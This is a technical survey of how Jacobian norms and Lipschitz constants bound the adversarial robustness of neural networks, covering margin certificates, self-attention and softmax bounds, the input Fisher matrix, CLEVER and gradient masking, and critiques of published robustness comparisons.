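The Jacobian of a trained network, computed at one input, measures the network's sensitivity only at that input. Proving that a prediction is stable requires a bound on its spectral norm that holds at every point a perturbation could reach. The proof is short once there is such a bound, but it is difficult to find one small enough to be useful.

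### The margin certificate

Suppose a classifier gives its highest logit to class c at the input x, and let j be any other class. Imagine adding the perturbation δ gradually, as tδ with t rising from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the gap between the two logits changes at the rate

(e_c − e_j)ᵀ J(x + tδ) δ

where e_c has a one in position c and zeros elsewhere, and e_j has its one in position j. The vector e_c − e_j has length √2. If the spectral norm of J is at most L at every point along the way, the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖ in total. The margin is the smallest of these gaps at x, so no rival class can overtake c as long as

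‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 5, the guaranteed radius is 2/(5√2), or about 0.28. L must be valid throughout a ball around x. If that ball is smaller than the calculated radius, the guarantee holds only within the ball.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the same result for all ℓp norms, a family of ways to measure the size of a vector. The factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p), and L must be measured in the same norm. For p = ∞, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single input coordinate. The factor is then 2, because the top logit can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while the runner-up rises by as much.

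The certificate is usually cautious even when L is exact. In a linear network with the earlier toy Jacobian, whose rows are (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), the spectral norm is 10.02 everywhere. If the second logit leads by 0.9, the certificate guarantees a radius of 0.064. The gap between the logits has a gradient of (−0.5, −9.5), with length 9.51, so the answer actually flips at a distance of 0.095. The certificate's factor of √2 allows for a perturbation that pushes the two logits in opposite directions equally fast, but the toy network's most sensitive direction moves almost only the first logit. Bounding the gradient of each gap directly avoids this loss but requires one bound per rival class.

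### Why the norm at one input guarantees nothing

Consider a network with a single input x and two logits, where the first is always 1 and the second is 1000 × max(0, x − 0.01). At x = 0 the first logit is larger by 1 and both derivatives are zero. Using the Jacobian's norm at x = 0 as the Lipschitz constant L would therefore give an infinite radius, yet the second logit becomes larger just beyond x = 0.011. With a steeper slope and a kink closer to 0, the predicted class could change arbitrarily close to x = 0 while the Jacobian there remained zero.

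The radius that can be certified for this network depends on the choice of ball. Within 0.01 of x = 0 the norm is zero, so the prediction is safe up to 0.01, which is almost the exact answer. Within 0.02 the largest norm is 1,000, and the formula guarantees safety only up to 0.0007.

The Lipschitz constant of a network over a ball is the largest spectral norm that J takes there, and the global constant is the largest over all inputs. Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, first state this correctly, but their next proposition equates the constant with the largest singular value of J, without the maximum over inputs. Using the norm at a test image in the certificate is the same mistake, and the resulting radius is only an estimate. If the network is smooth and J changes by at most M per unit of distance, the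 certificate can instead use ‖J(x)‖ + Mr, which bounds the norm everywhere within radius r of x. Networks of rectified units generally have no such M, because their Jacobians are discontinuous.

Sampling more inputs does not give a proof either. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small networks with only two inputs so that a fine grid could come close to the true maximum. For a ten-layer network, the data points gave a lower bound of 10.04 and a randomised search gave 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1. The CLEVER method samples gradient norms around an input and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to their maximum. Luo and colleagues point out that its estimate is not a formal certificate.

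### The product bound

The simplest valid L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. It holds at every input because the on-off matrices Z in J = W_m Z_{m−1} ⋯ Z₁W₁ never have a norm above 1:

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_m‖ × ⋯ × ‖W₁‖ for every x.

Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which add a function φ(x) to their input x. Each block contributes a factor of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ to the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. With 50 blocks and a constant of 0.5 for each φ, the bound is about 640 million. But if every φ(x) were −0.5x, the network would shrink every change to its input by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

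The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. The units between layers can improve this alignment only by switching components off. Scaman and Virmaux show that if the two directions are random and the layer is wide, the best choice of switches preserves only 1/π of the stretch. If one singular value also dominates in every layer, the product for five layers, which have four sets of units between them, is about π⁴, or 97, times too large. Trained layers are not random, but the product was also too large for the networks with two inputs, and the gap widened sharply with depth.

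| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Largest norm found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip, an improved bound proposed by Scaman and Virmaux, splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and finds, for each pair, the pattern of switches that amplifies a change in the input most. It accounts for misaligned directions within a pair, but still multiplies the bounds for the pairs together. On AlexNet, with different weights from those that Szegedy and colleagues used, the plain product was 36.2 million, and an approximate version of SeqLip reduced it to 5.45 million. Even with a margin of 10, that would certify a radius of only about 0.0000013, far smaller than the 0.004 change made by shifting one pixel by one of 255 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

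The product bound also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Multiplying the weights into one rectified unit by 100 and dividing the weights out of it by 100 doesn't change the function the network computes. But if both layers were identity matrices, this rescaling raises the product of their norms from 1 to 100. A large product can therefore result from poorly scaled weights and be unrelated to brittleness.

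### Exact constants and relaxations

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers of weights and one layer of rectified units. They proved this by encoding a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, in the network's weights. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant in polynomial time for every such network. The Jacobian is W₂ZW₁, and an algorithm must find the on-off pattern Z that gives the largest norm. With 300 hidden units there are about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

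NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some instances can still be solved exactly. Mixed-integer programming can find the exact Lipschitz constant within a ball by representing each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable, though Luo and colleagues note that this works only for small networks.

Relaxations give a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but not necessarily its exact value. LipSDP, for example, describes each unit by inequalities that it must satisfy. When the input to a rectified unit changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to find the smallest upper bound it can prove from inequalities of this kind. The bound is valid because every real unit satisfies the inequalities, but it may be too high because they also allow behaviour that the real network never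 shows. The optimisation also becomes computationally demanding as the number of units grows.

Restricting the problem to a small ball around an input often helps more than improving the global method. Near a given photograph, many units cannot change state, so their entries in Z are fixed. The Fast-Lip method uses this to bound the gradients. The resulting constant applies only near that photograph, so each new photograph requires a new computation.

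### Self-attention

Self-attention, an operation in the transformers behind current language models, has no global Lipschitz constant. Its output for each token is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so changing the input changes both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this makes the Jacobian unbounded. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax of a·xᵢxⱼ and the number a stands for the query and key weights, which determine the dot products. If xᵢ = 0, all the dot products are zero and token i attends equally to all n tokens. The derivative of its output with respect to xᵢ is then

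1/n + a × (variance of the tokens).

For the three tokens 0, t and −t, with a = 1, the derivative for the first token is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100. A slight increase in the first token shifts its attention towards t and away from −t. This moves the average more when t and −t are further apart, so no finite constant bounds the derivative for every t.

This result shows that the upper bound Zhang and colleagues give for the Jacobian norm of a transformer is wrong. Their formula contains the value, output and feed-forward weights, but neither the query and key weights nor the size of the tokens. Raising a or t makes the true norm arbitrarily large while the formula's value stays the same. Their theoretical robustness ranking, which puts a vision transformer ahead of three convolutional networks, depends on this formula. Even with a correct formula, comparing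 upper bounds that may be a thousand times too large would not show which network is more robust.

In practice the inputs to attention are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the lack of a global constant as no significant limitation for that reason. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, trace the bound to normalisation layers, which rescale every token before attention uses it. For n tokens of length at most R, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

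√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where V is the matrix of value weights and A combines the query and key weights. The constant exists, but it can be huge. In a model with 768 numbers per token, normalisation typically gives tokens a length of about √768. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 84,000 for a single head in a single layer.

For some inputs, the local Lipschitz constant of attention does grow as √n, where n is the number of tokens. If every token attends to the same one, moving that token moves all n outputs together, and the combined change is √n times as large as the change in one output. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs to the attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 that produced this growth. With real text, the constant grew closer to the fourth root of n. At that rate, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would raise it about threefold instead of tenfold. The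 constructed inputs were vectors fed directly to attention, so they do not show that any actual text could produce the faster growth.

Normalisation also adds sensitivity. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, which greatly amplifies changes to a token whose entries are nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.00001 caps the amplification at about 316, before any learned rescaling. A certificate for the whole transformer has to include this factor for every normalisation layer.

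Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtained a tighter bound by looking at where the attention goes. For a matrix X of tokens with attention weights P, they prove

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖S(Pᵢ)‖)

where Pᵢ holds the weights for token i and S(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax. If each token attends almost entirely to one other, S is nearly zero and the second term disappears. The bound can grow faster with n than that of Castin and colleagues, but it was tighter on the vision models that Yudin and colleagues tested, and they also turned the S term into a training penalty.

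The tighter bound holds at X but, like any norm at a single input, may not hold at nearby inputs. A perturbation may split concentrated attention, which raises S. To get a certificate, one must also bound P over the whole ball.

Kim and colleagues instead propose replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances and using the same weights for queries and keys. The Lipschitz constant of this version grows roughly as √n log n and does not depend on the size of the tokens.

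### The constant of softmax

The matrix S(p) also determines how sensitive a classifier's probabilities are to its logits. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had reported 1/4.

For Euclidean length, the upper bound of 1/2 follows from the row sums of the softmax Jacobian S. The diagonal entry in row i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the absolute values of the other entries in the row add up to the same amount. The absolute values in each row therefore sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2, and no eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed the largest such sum. A bound of 1/4 is too small, because with two equally likely classes S has rows (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4), and its largest eigenvalue is 1/2. With more than two classes, the largest eigenvalue can approach 1/2 but not reach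 it, because softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly zero.

For a particular p, Yudin and colleagues give a sharper bound on ‖S(p)‖ of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. For the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this bound is 0.135, which equals the exact norm, while the row-sum bound is 0.18. On attention weights from a large vision transformer, their bound had an average error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for the row-sum bound.

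If a classifier's logits have Lipschitz constant L, its probabilities therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most L/2. The radius certified from the gap between the probabilities is never larger than the radius certified from the logits. With two classes, for example, a logit margin of 2 corresponds to a probability gap of 0.76. For L = 5, the certified radius is then 0.22 from the probabilities and 0.28 from the logits.

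### The input Fisher matrix

The input Fisher information matrix combines the Jacobian with the classifier's confidence. It is derived from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the prediction at x and q is the prediction at x + δ, the divergence is Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

For a softmax classifier, the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input is Jᵀ(eₖ − p). The average of these gradients, weighted by the probabilities, is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The first-order term of the divergence therefore vanishes, which leaves

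KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the weighted average of the products of these gradients with their own transposes:

F = Jᵀ [Σₖ pₖ(eₖ − p)(eₖ − p)ᵀ] J = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

A perturbation that raises all the logits equally contributes nothing to F, and F is small when the classifier is confident, because S(p) is.

It follows that ‖F‖ ≤ ‖S(p)‖ ‖J‖². Zhang and colleagues give the bound in their main text as max pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖², which is too small. If J is the identity and two classes are equally likely, F equals S and has a norm of 1/2, but their formula gives 1/4. The version in their appendix includes the missing factor of 2 and gives 1/2. The main text's bound for deep networks has the same error in the factor that multiplies the squared norms of the layers.

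Like the Jacobian at a single input, F gives no guarantee at a finite distance. A confident classifier can have a small F and still be easy to fool, although Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as the sign of a stable and robust region. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes gives one of them a probability of 0.999, a logit margin of 6.9, and J has a spectral norm of 10 in the direction that drives the two logits apart. Then ‖F‖ is only 0.2, but a perturbation of length 0.49 makes the classes equally likely. The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.024, and the true value is 0.69. Zhang and colleagues found errors below 0.002 on 500 CIFAR-10 images for each of four networks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and concluded that the error is negligible in practice. Their result covers only those networks and perturbations and does not make the formula a bound.

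### Units and the choice of norm

Rescaling the logits or the inputs changes the Jacobian norm but not the decisions. Rescaling the logits does not affect the margin certificate, because the margin and L scale by the same factor, but it does change the Fisher matrix F. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes ‖F‖ 10,000 times larger at an input where two classes tie, and practically zero at an input where the margin was 2.

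Rescaling the inputs is harmless if they all share one unit. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes L 255 times smaller and the certified radius 255 times larger, so the certificate covers the same photographs. Rescaling can matter when the inputs have different units. In a model that uses a person's age and income, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars makes the derivative with respect to income 1,000 times larger and changes which combinations of age and income lie within a given distance of x. Someone has to choose how many dollars count as much as one year, because the Jacobian does not determine this.

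The choice of norm also matters, even for images. A certified radius of 0.28 in the Euclidean norm covers a change of up to 0.28 to a single pixel value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the radius covers a change of only 0.28/√3072, or about 0.005, to each value, which is little more than one brightness level out of 255.

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, respond to the problem of input units with a measure that does not depend on them. Let ℓ be a quantity of interest, such as the loss −log p_y for the label y. Their influence measure is

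max over h of (∇ℓ · h)² / (hᵀFh) = ∇ℓ F⁺ ∇ℓᵀ

where h is a direction of change in the input, ∇ℓ is the gradient as a row vector and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. The measure compares the change in the loss with the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the distance in pixels. Dividing all derivatives by 255 divides the numerator and the denominator by the same amount. Shu and Zhu prove that the measure stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of input coordinates. Rescaling the logits does change it, because that alters the probabilities.

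A serious drawback of this invariance is that the influence can fail to reflect the size of the Jacobian. For the loss −log p_y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the influence is at most (1 − p_y)/p_y. It reaches this bound whenever some change to the input raises the logit of y relative to the others without changing the differences among those others, which is almost always possible with thousands of pixels and ten classes. The influence of a whole image then depends only on the label's probability. Two classifiers that both give the label a probability of 0.9 score 1/9, even if one has a Jacobian 1,000 times larger than the other.

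Shu and Zhu's experiments are consistent with this. They mixed 2,700 artificial images, each made of two overlapping digits labelled as one of them, into 54,000 ordinary MNIST training images. Their measure picked out the artificial images with better precision and recall than the Jacobian norm did. Ranking images by how little probability the network gives to their label is a sensible way to find mislabelled or ambiguous examples, but it does not show how far an image must be perturbed before the network classifies it differently.

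## Measured sensitivity compared with measured vulnerability in image classifiers

Provable bounds for trained networks are usually too loose to show which of two networks is more robust. Many researchers have instead measured Jacobians at real images and checked whether networks with larger Jacobians make more mistakes on ordinary test images or under attack. An attack can miss a harmful change, so attack results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Certificates give a lower bound, and *LiST* (2026) uses both to bracket the true value.

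### Sensitivity and ordinary test error

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected image classifiers with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over test images. This norm measures sensitivity to random changes in the input, not to the worst-case change. On CIFAR-10 they compared 2,160 networks that differed in width, depth, type of unit, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. All 2,160 classified every training image correctly, so poor test accuracy could not be due to a failure to learn the training set. Networks with larger norms tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy (the generalisation gap), both on CIFAR-10 and on the three other datasets.

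The Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Some of the correlation may therefore come from confidence, since the derivatives of the probabilities shrink when a network's prediction is confident, and networks that generalise well are likely to make confident predictions on test images.

Novak and colleagues also moved the input of an MNIST network along an ellipse that passed through three training digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit but stayed roughly constant along ellipses placed at random. The rate at which units switched on or off along the path also fell near the digits. This rate does not involve the softmax, so confidence cannot fully explain the drop. A norm measured at a real image may therefore understate the network's sensitivity a short distance away, where an attack would move the image.

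Sensitivity also follows test error through double descent. As a network gets wider, its test error often rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit the training data, then falls again. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and found that lower and upper estimates of the Lipschitz constant peaked along with the test loss. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

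Low sensitivity can accompany high error. A network that gives nearly the same output for every image has a very small Jacobian but is useless as a classifier. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the Lipschitz estimate rose as long as the network could memorise the wrong labels, then fell once the network no longer could.

### Sampled norms and the Lipschitz constant

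Khromov and Singh's lower estimate is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training image, and their upper estimate is the product of the layers' norms. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper estimate was already around 10²⁷ before training.

The true Lipschitz constant, at least near realistic images, appears to be close to the lower estimate, which is the largest Jacobian norm at the data points. In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the training points gave 135.8 and a dense sample of a million points gave 144.2, while the upper bound from multiplying the layers' norms together was 389.1. The training points came close to the dense sample because the function changed fastest near the boundaries between classes, where some of them lay. A dense sample is impossible with photographs, so for a ResNet18 the norm was computed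 at a million mixtures of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest norms. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarially altered images raised the lower estimate only slightly.

These tests are good evidence that the product bound is far too high, but weaker evidence that the lower estimate is accurate, because none of them searched directly for the input with the largest norm. In the small two-input networks of Scaman and Virmaux, a grid search found a norm 1.7 times the largest at any data point. An error of that size might not matter when comparing networks whose norms differ tenfold, but it would invalidate a robustness certificate.

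Even the lower estimate would require about 1.2 million Jacobians to cover ImageNet. Khromov and Singh estimate that this would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used 200,000 images instead.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

CLEVER is a robustness score that combines sampled gradients with the margin. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, define it for an image x, its predicted class c and a rival class t as

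score = min(g(x)/L, R)

where g is the logit of c minus the logit of t, and L is the largest gradient length of g within distance R of x. If L were exact, no change shorter than the score could make t overtake c. CLEVER estimates L by drawing batches of random points around x and recording the largest gradient length in each batch. It then fits a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses that limit as L.

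On a seven-layer CIFAR network, with 100 batches of 200 points, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.024. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, needed changes of length 0.101 on average. The score is below the attack's result, as a valid lower bound should be, but a score that was too high could also be below it if the attack was far from optimal.

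In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not guarantee it. In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each pixel value in steps of 1/255 before it reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding barely alters the image, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

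CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, and the staircase has them. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite but very large Lipschitz constant. Sampling can still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. For an image with 3,072 pixel values and 20,000 samples, there would be about a 94% chance that no sample lands on a ramp if the ramps took up a billionth of each step.

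Gradient masking is the general name for this problem, in which local derivatives are small or misleading but harmful changes to the input still exist nearby. It can arise unintentionally, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its derivative to zero. Goodfellow's main practical concern was that CLEVER does not indicate when this happens, so a good score could mean either that the network is robust or that the measurement has failed.

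Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for evaluators who can see inside the network. An evaluator who finds a staircase function can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. They added that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that sampling many points may escape a small region of masked gradients. They tested the approximation on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs, masking the gradients either by reducing each colour channel from eight bits to three or by JPEG compression. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the unmasked network, so neither form of masking falsely raised them.

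The reply covers only gradient masking that the evaluator has noticed and can remove. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. Even without masking, the gradients give only an estimate of L.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and calls for a metric to measure it, so that evaluators need not design a new attack for every suspicious network. A simple check is to compare the output change that the Jacobian predicts with the actual change over a step of realistic size. For the staircase network, the Jacobian predicts no change, but a step of 8/255 affects the output almost as much as it would without the staircase.

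### The Fisher norm and attack success

Zhang and colleagues proposed the spectral norm of the input Fisher information matrix, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the input changes, as a robustness metric that does not depend on any particular attack. They compared it with two gradient measures and with two 20-step attacks, CW and projected gradient descent (PGD). Their "Lipschitz constant" is the gradient norm only at the image itself. Their "CLEVER" is the largest gradient norm among 100 nearby points. Unlike the original CLEVER score, it does not use the margin, and a higher value means less robustness. PGD repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss, while changing no pixel value by more than 8/255.

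In the first experiment, training a ResNet18 on CW attacks lowered its average Fisher norm by 66% and the success rate of the CW attack by 68%. But the success rate of PGD fell by only 13% in relative terms, to 87% of images. The fall in the Fisher norm was therefore a poor guide to robustness against PGD, which was not used in training.

The table shows results for four networks on CIFAR-10, all trained on CW attacks. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack.

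| Network | Gradient norm | Fisher norm | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical ranking, from least to most robust, is DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. They describe it as largely consistent with these results, but VGG16, which they rank second least robust, is the most robust on every measure. The Fisher norm also ranks the vision transformer ViT-B-16 as more robust than ResNet18, although both attacks succeed more often against ViT-B-16. With only four networks, a random ordering has a 17% chance of matching the CW ranking at least as well as the Fisher norm does, and a 38% chance of doing so for the PGD ranking.

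The samples also seem small. Zhang and colleagues give a sample size of 500, but the percentages in the table match whole numbers of images out of 77, 74, 33 and 84 (13/33 and 32/33 for ViT-B-16, for example). The attacks therefore probably used about 100 images per network, of which ViT-B-16 classified only a third correctly before the attack. The difference between ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 could then easily be chance, and the table as a whole is poor evidence for or against the Fisher norm.

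VGG16's low attack success may partly reflect gradient masking. Even the ordinarily trained VGG16 withstood PGD on 23% of images, while the other three ordinarily trained networks withstood it on 1% or fewer. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and both this gradient and the Fisher norm nearly vanish when a network is very confident. High confidence could therefore produce both a low Fisher norm and a failed attack in a network that is not robust. The CW attack uses logits and would avoid this problem, but here it was much weaker than PGD on all four networks, so its low success rate against VGG16 does not rule out gradient masking.

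Zhang and colleagues also average the reciprocal of the Fisher norm over images, so that higher values mean more robustness. This average ranks the four networks in the same order as the CW attack, but a few images can dominate it. For VGG16 the average is 97,686, although the reciprocal of the average Fisher norm is only about 11. For the CW-trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 124.61 in one place and 186.46 in another, although the two average Fisher norms differ by only 6%. Another table in the appendix, possibly for networks with different training, ranks VGG16 last on CIFAR-10 with a value of 1.04.

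The gradient measure does worse when datasets are compared. ResNet18 had an average gradient norm of 0.17 on ImageNet, 0.29 on CIFAR-100 and 0.57 on chest X-rays, but the CW attack succeeded on 95%, 62% and 37% of images respectively, the opposite of the order the norms would suggest. PGD succeeded on every ImageNet image, although the ImageNet percentages may rest on as few as 21 images. Margins could explain the reversal, because with 1,000 classes the second-highest logit is often close to the highest, and a small change is enough to flip the prediction. However, Zhang and colleagues did not report margins.

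The choice of norm may contribute too. PGD limits the change to each pixel value, so the sum of the absolute gradient entries determines the attack's first-order effect. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this sum can be from 1 to 388 times the gradient's Euclidean length.

When a network's gradients are unavailable, Zhang and colleagues estimate the Fisher norm by changing the image in random directions and measuring how the probabilities change. On the X-rays this gave 0.0056, compared with 5.95 from the gradients, so the estimate was about 1,060 times too small. On CIFAR-100 it gave 0.0032 compared with 0.73, about 230 times too small. Random changes almost always miss the most sensitive direction, so the estimate is roughly the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix instead of the largest. If one eigenvalue dominates, the average over 150,528 pixel values is less than a hundred-thousandth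 of it.

Zhang and colleagues' own test on random matrices shows the same failure. With 10,000 inputs and 10 classes, the estimate from 1,000 random directions in the input space fell 99.8% below the largest eigenvalue, while the estimate from random directions in the space of classes fell only 14% below it. The second method requires gradients. Both estimates rank the X-rays as more sensitive than CIFAR-100, which Zhang and colleagues find reassuring, but the ratio between the datasets shrinks from 8.2 to 1.75. Two datasets are also too few to show that the estimates would usually agree on the order.

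On CIFAR-100, computing the Fisher norm from gradients took 3.2 times as long as a PGD attack for ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long for ViT-B-16.

A stronger test would use AutoAttack, a suite of attacks with no settings to tune, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes as a common choice for reliable comparisons. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, would supply many more models. Zhang and colleagues leave those models to future work, citing the computation required.

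### Architectures, training runs and single images

Networks with different architectures may differ in logit scale, margins and accuracy as well as in their Jacobians, and the same attack or verification method may work better on one than on another. Abduweili and Liu measured Lipschitz constants and certified accuracy for small MNIST networks with two to four layers. They certified images with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values for each unit through the network. The two-layer networks had constants between 69 and 76 and certified accuracy of 86% to 87%, while the four-layer networks had constants between 95 and 103 and certified accuracy of 58% to 59%.

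Abuduweili and Liu attribute the fall to the larger constants, but results for other networks in the same paper suggest that depth matters separately. A four-layer network trained with a penalty on large weights had a constant of 87.0 and certified accuracy of 67.5%, while a three-layer network trained without the penalty had certified accuracy of 80.6% despite a slightly larger constant of 89.5. Interval bounds generally get looser with every layer, so some of the apparent loss of robustness may come from less precise verification. They acknowledge that they left out the margins as well.

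Comparing training runs of one architecture is fairer. Novak and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as the labels (correct or random), data augmentation (on or off) or batch size (small or the full training set). The setting that reduced the generalisation gap also tended to reduce the Jacobian norm. Width and depth cannot explain the difference within a pair, because both networks had the same architecture. However, the setting could have affected the Jacobian and generalisation independently, so the results do not show that the smaller Jacobian caused the better generalisation. The study also did not include adversarial attacks.

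*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared certified local Lipschitz estimates with attacks on two MNIST networks, one ordinarily trained and one robustly trained, both at least 98% accurate. It reports that the estimates, averaged over 20 points, agreed with the failure rates under attack as the permitted change grew. Some of this agreement is expected for any network, because the exact Lipschitz constant cannot fall as the ball grows, and a perfect attack cannot succeed less often when larger changes are allowed. Only the difference between the two networks is informative, and it comes from a single pair.

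Comparing images within one network removes differences in architecture, training and overall logit scale, but the margin still varies from image to image. One image can therefore be much easier to attack than another with an equally large gradient.

Novak and colleagues found that the images with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The softmax shrinks the derivatives of any confident answer, so a confident mistake can look as stable as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 to 0.90 across CIFAR-10 images between the reciprocal Fisher norm and a gradient-based Lipschitz measure. Both quantities come from the same Jacobian, so their agreement does not show whether either predicts a successful attack.

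A large margin does not guarantee a small Jacobian. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily small loss and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same input. Such a classifier can still be robust, because scaling up the logits of a robust linear classifier produces all three properties. A more informative test would divide the gap between the top two logits by the norm of that gap's gradient. It would then compare the result for each image with the smallest change that a strong attack needs to alter the prediction. Weng and colleagues report CLEVER scores and attack distances averaged over images, and these averages do not show whether the images with the lowest scores are the easiest to attack.

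## Attacks along the directions the Jacobian singles out

If a network is most vulnerable along the top singular vector v₁ of its Jacobian, moving an image along v₁ should do more damage than moving it equally far in another direction. Random directions are easy to outperform. *JIVE* found that random perturbations in image generators generally failed to alter the final image meaningfully. The gradient that an ordinary attack follows is harder to outperform, and in classifiers the direction that moves the output furthest is not always the one that changes the predicted class.

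### Moving the output and changing the answer

To change a prediction from class c to class j, an attack has to close the gap between two logits. With e_j and e_c as in the margin certificate, the direction that closes it fastest is Jᵀ(e_j − e_c). In terms of the singular values and vectors of J,

Jᵀ(e_j − e_c) = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · (e_j − e_c)) vᵢ.

The weight of each input direction vᵢ is therefore proportional to its singular value and to how strongly its output direction uᵢ changes the gap. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for networks that map one function to another, with the network's current error in place of e_j − e_c, and concludes that the most harmful direction need not be close to v₁. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which studies networks that predict brain responses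 to images, similarly distinguishes the top singular vectors, which change the whole set of outputs most, from an attack on one output, which follows that output's gradient.

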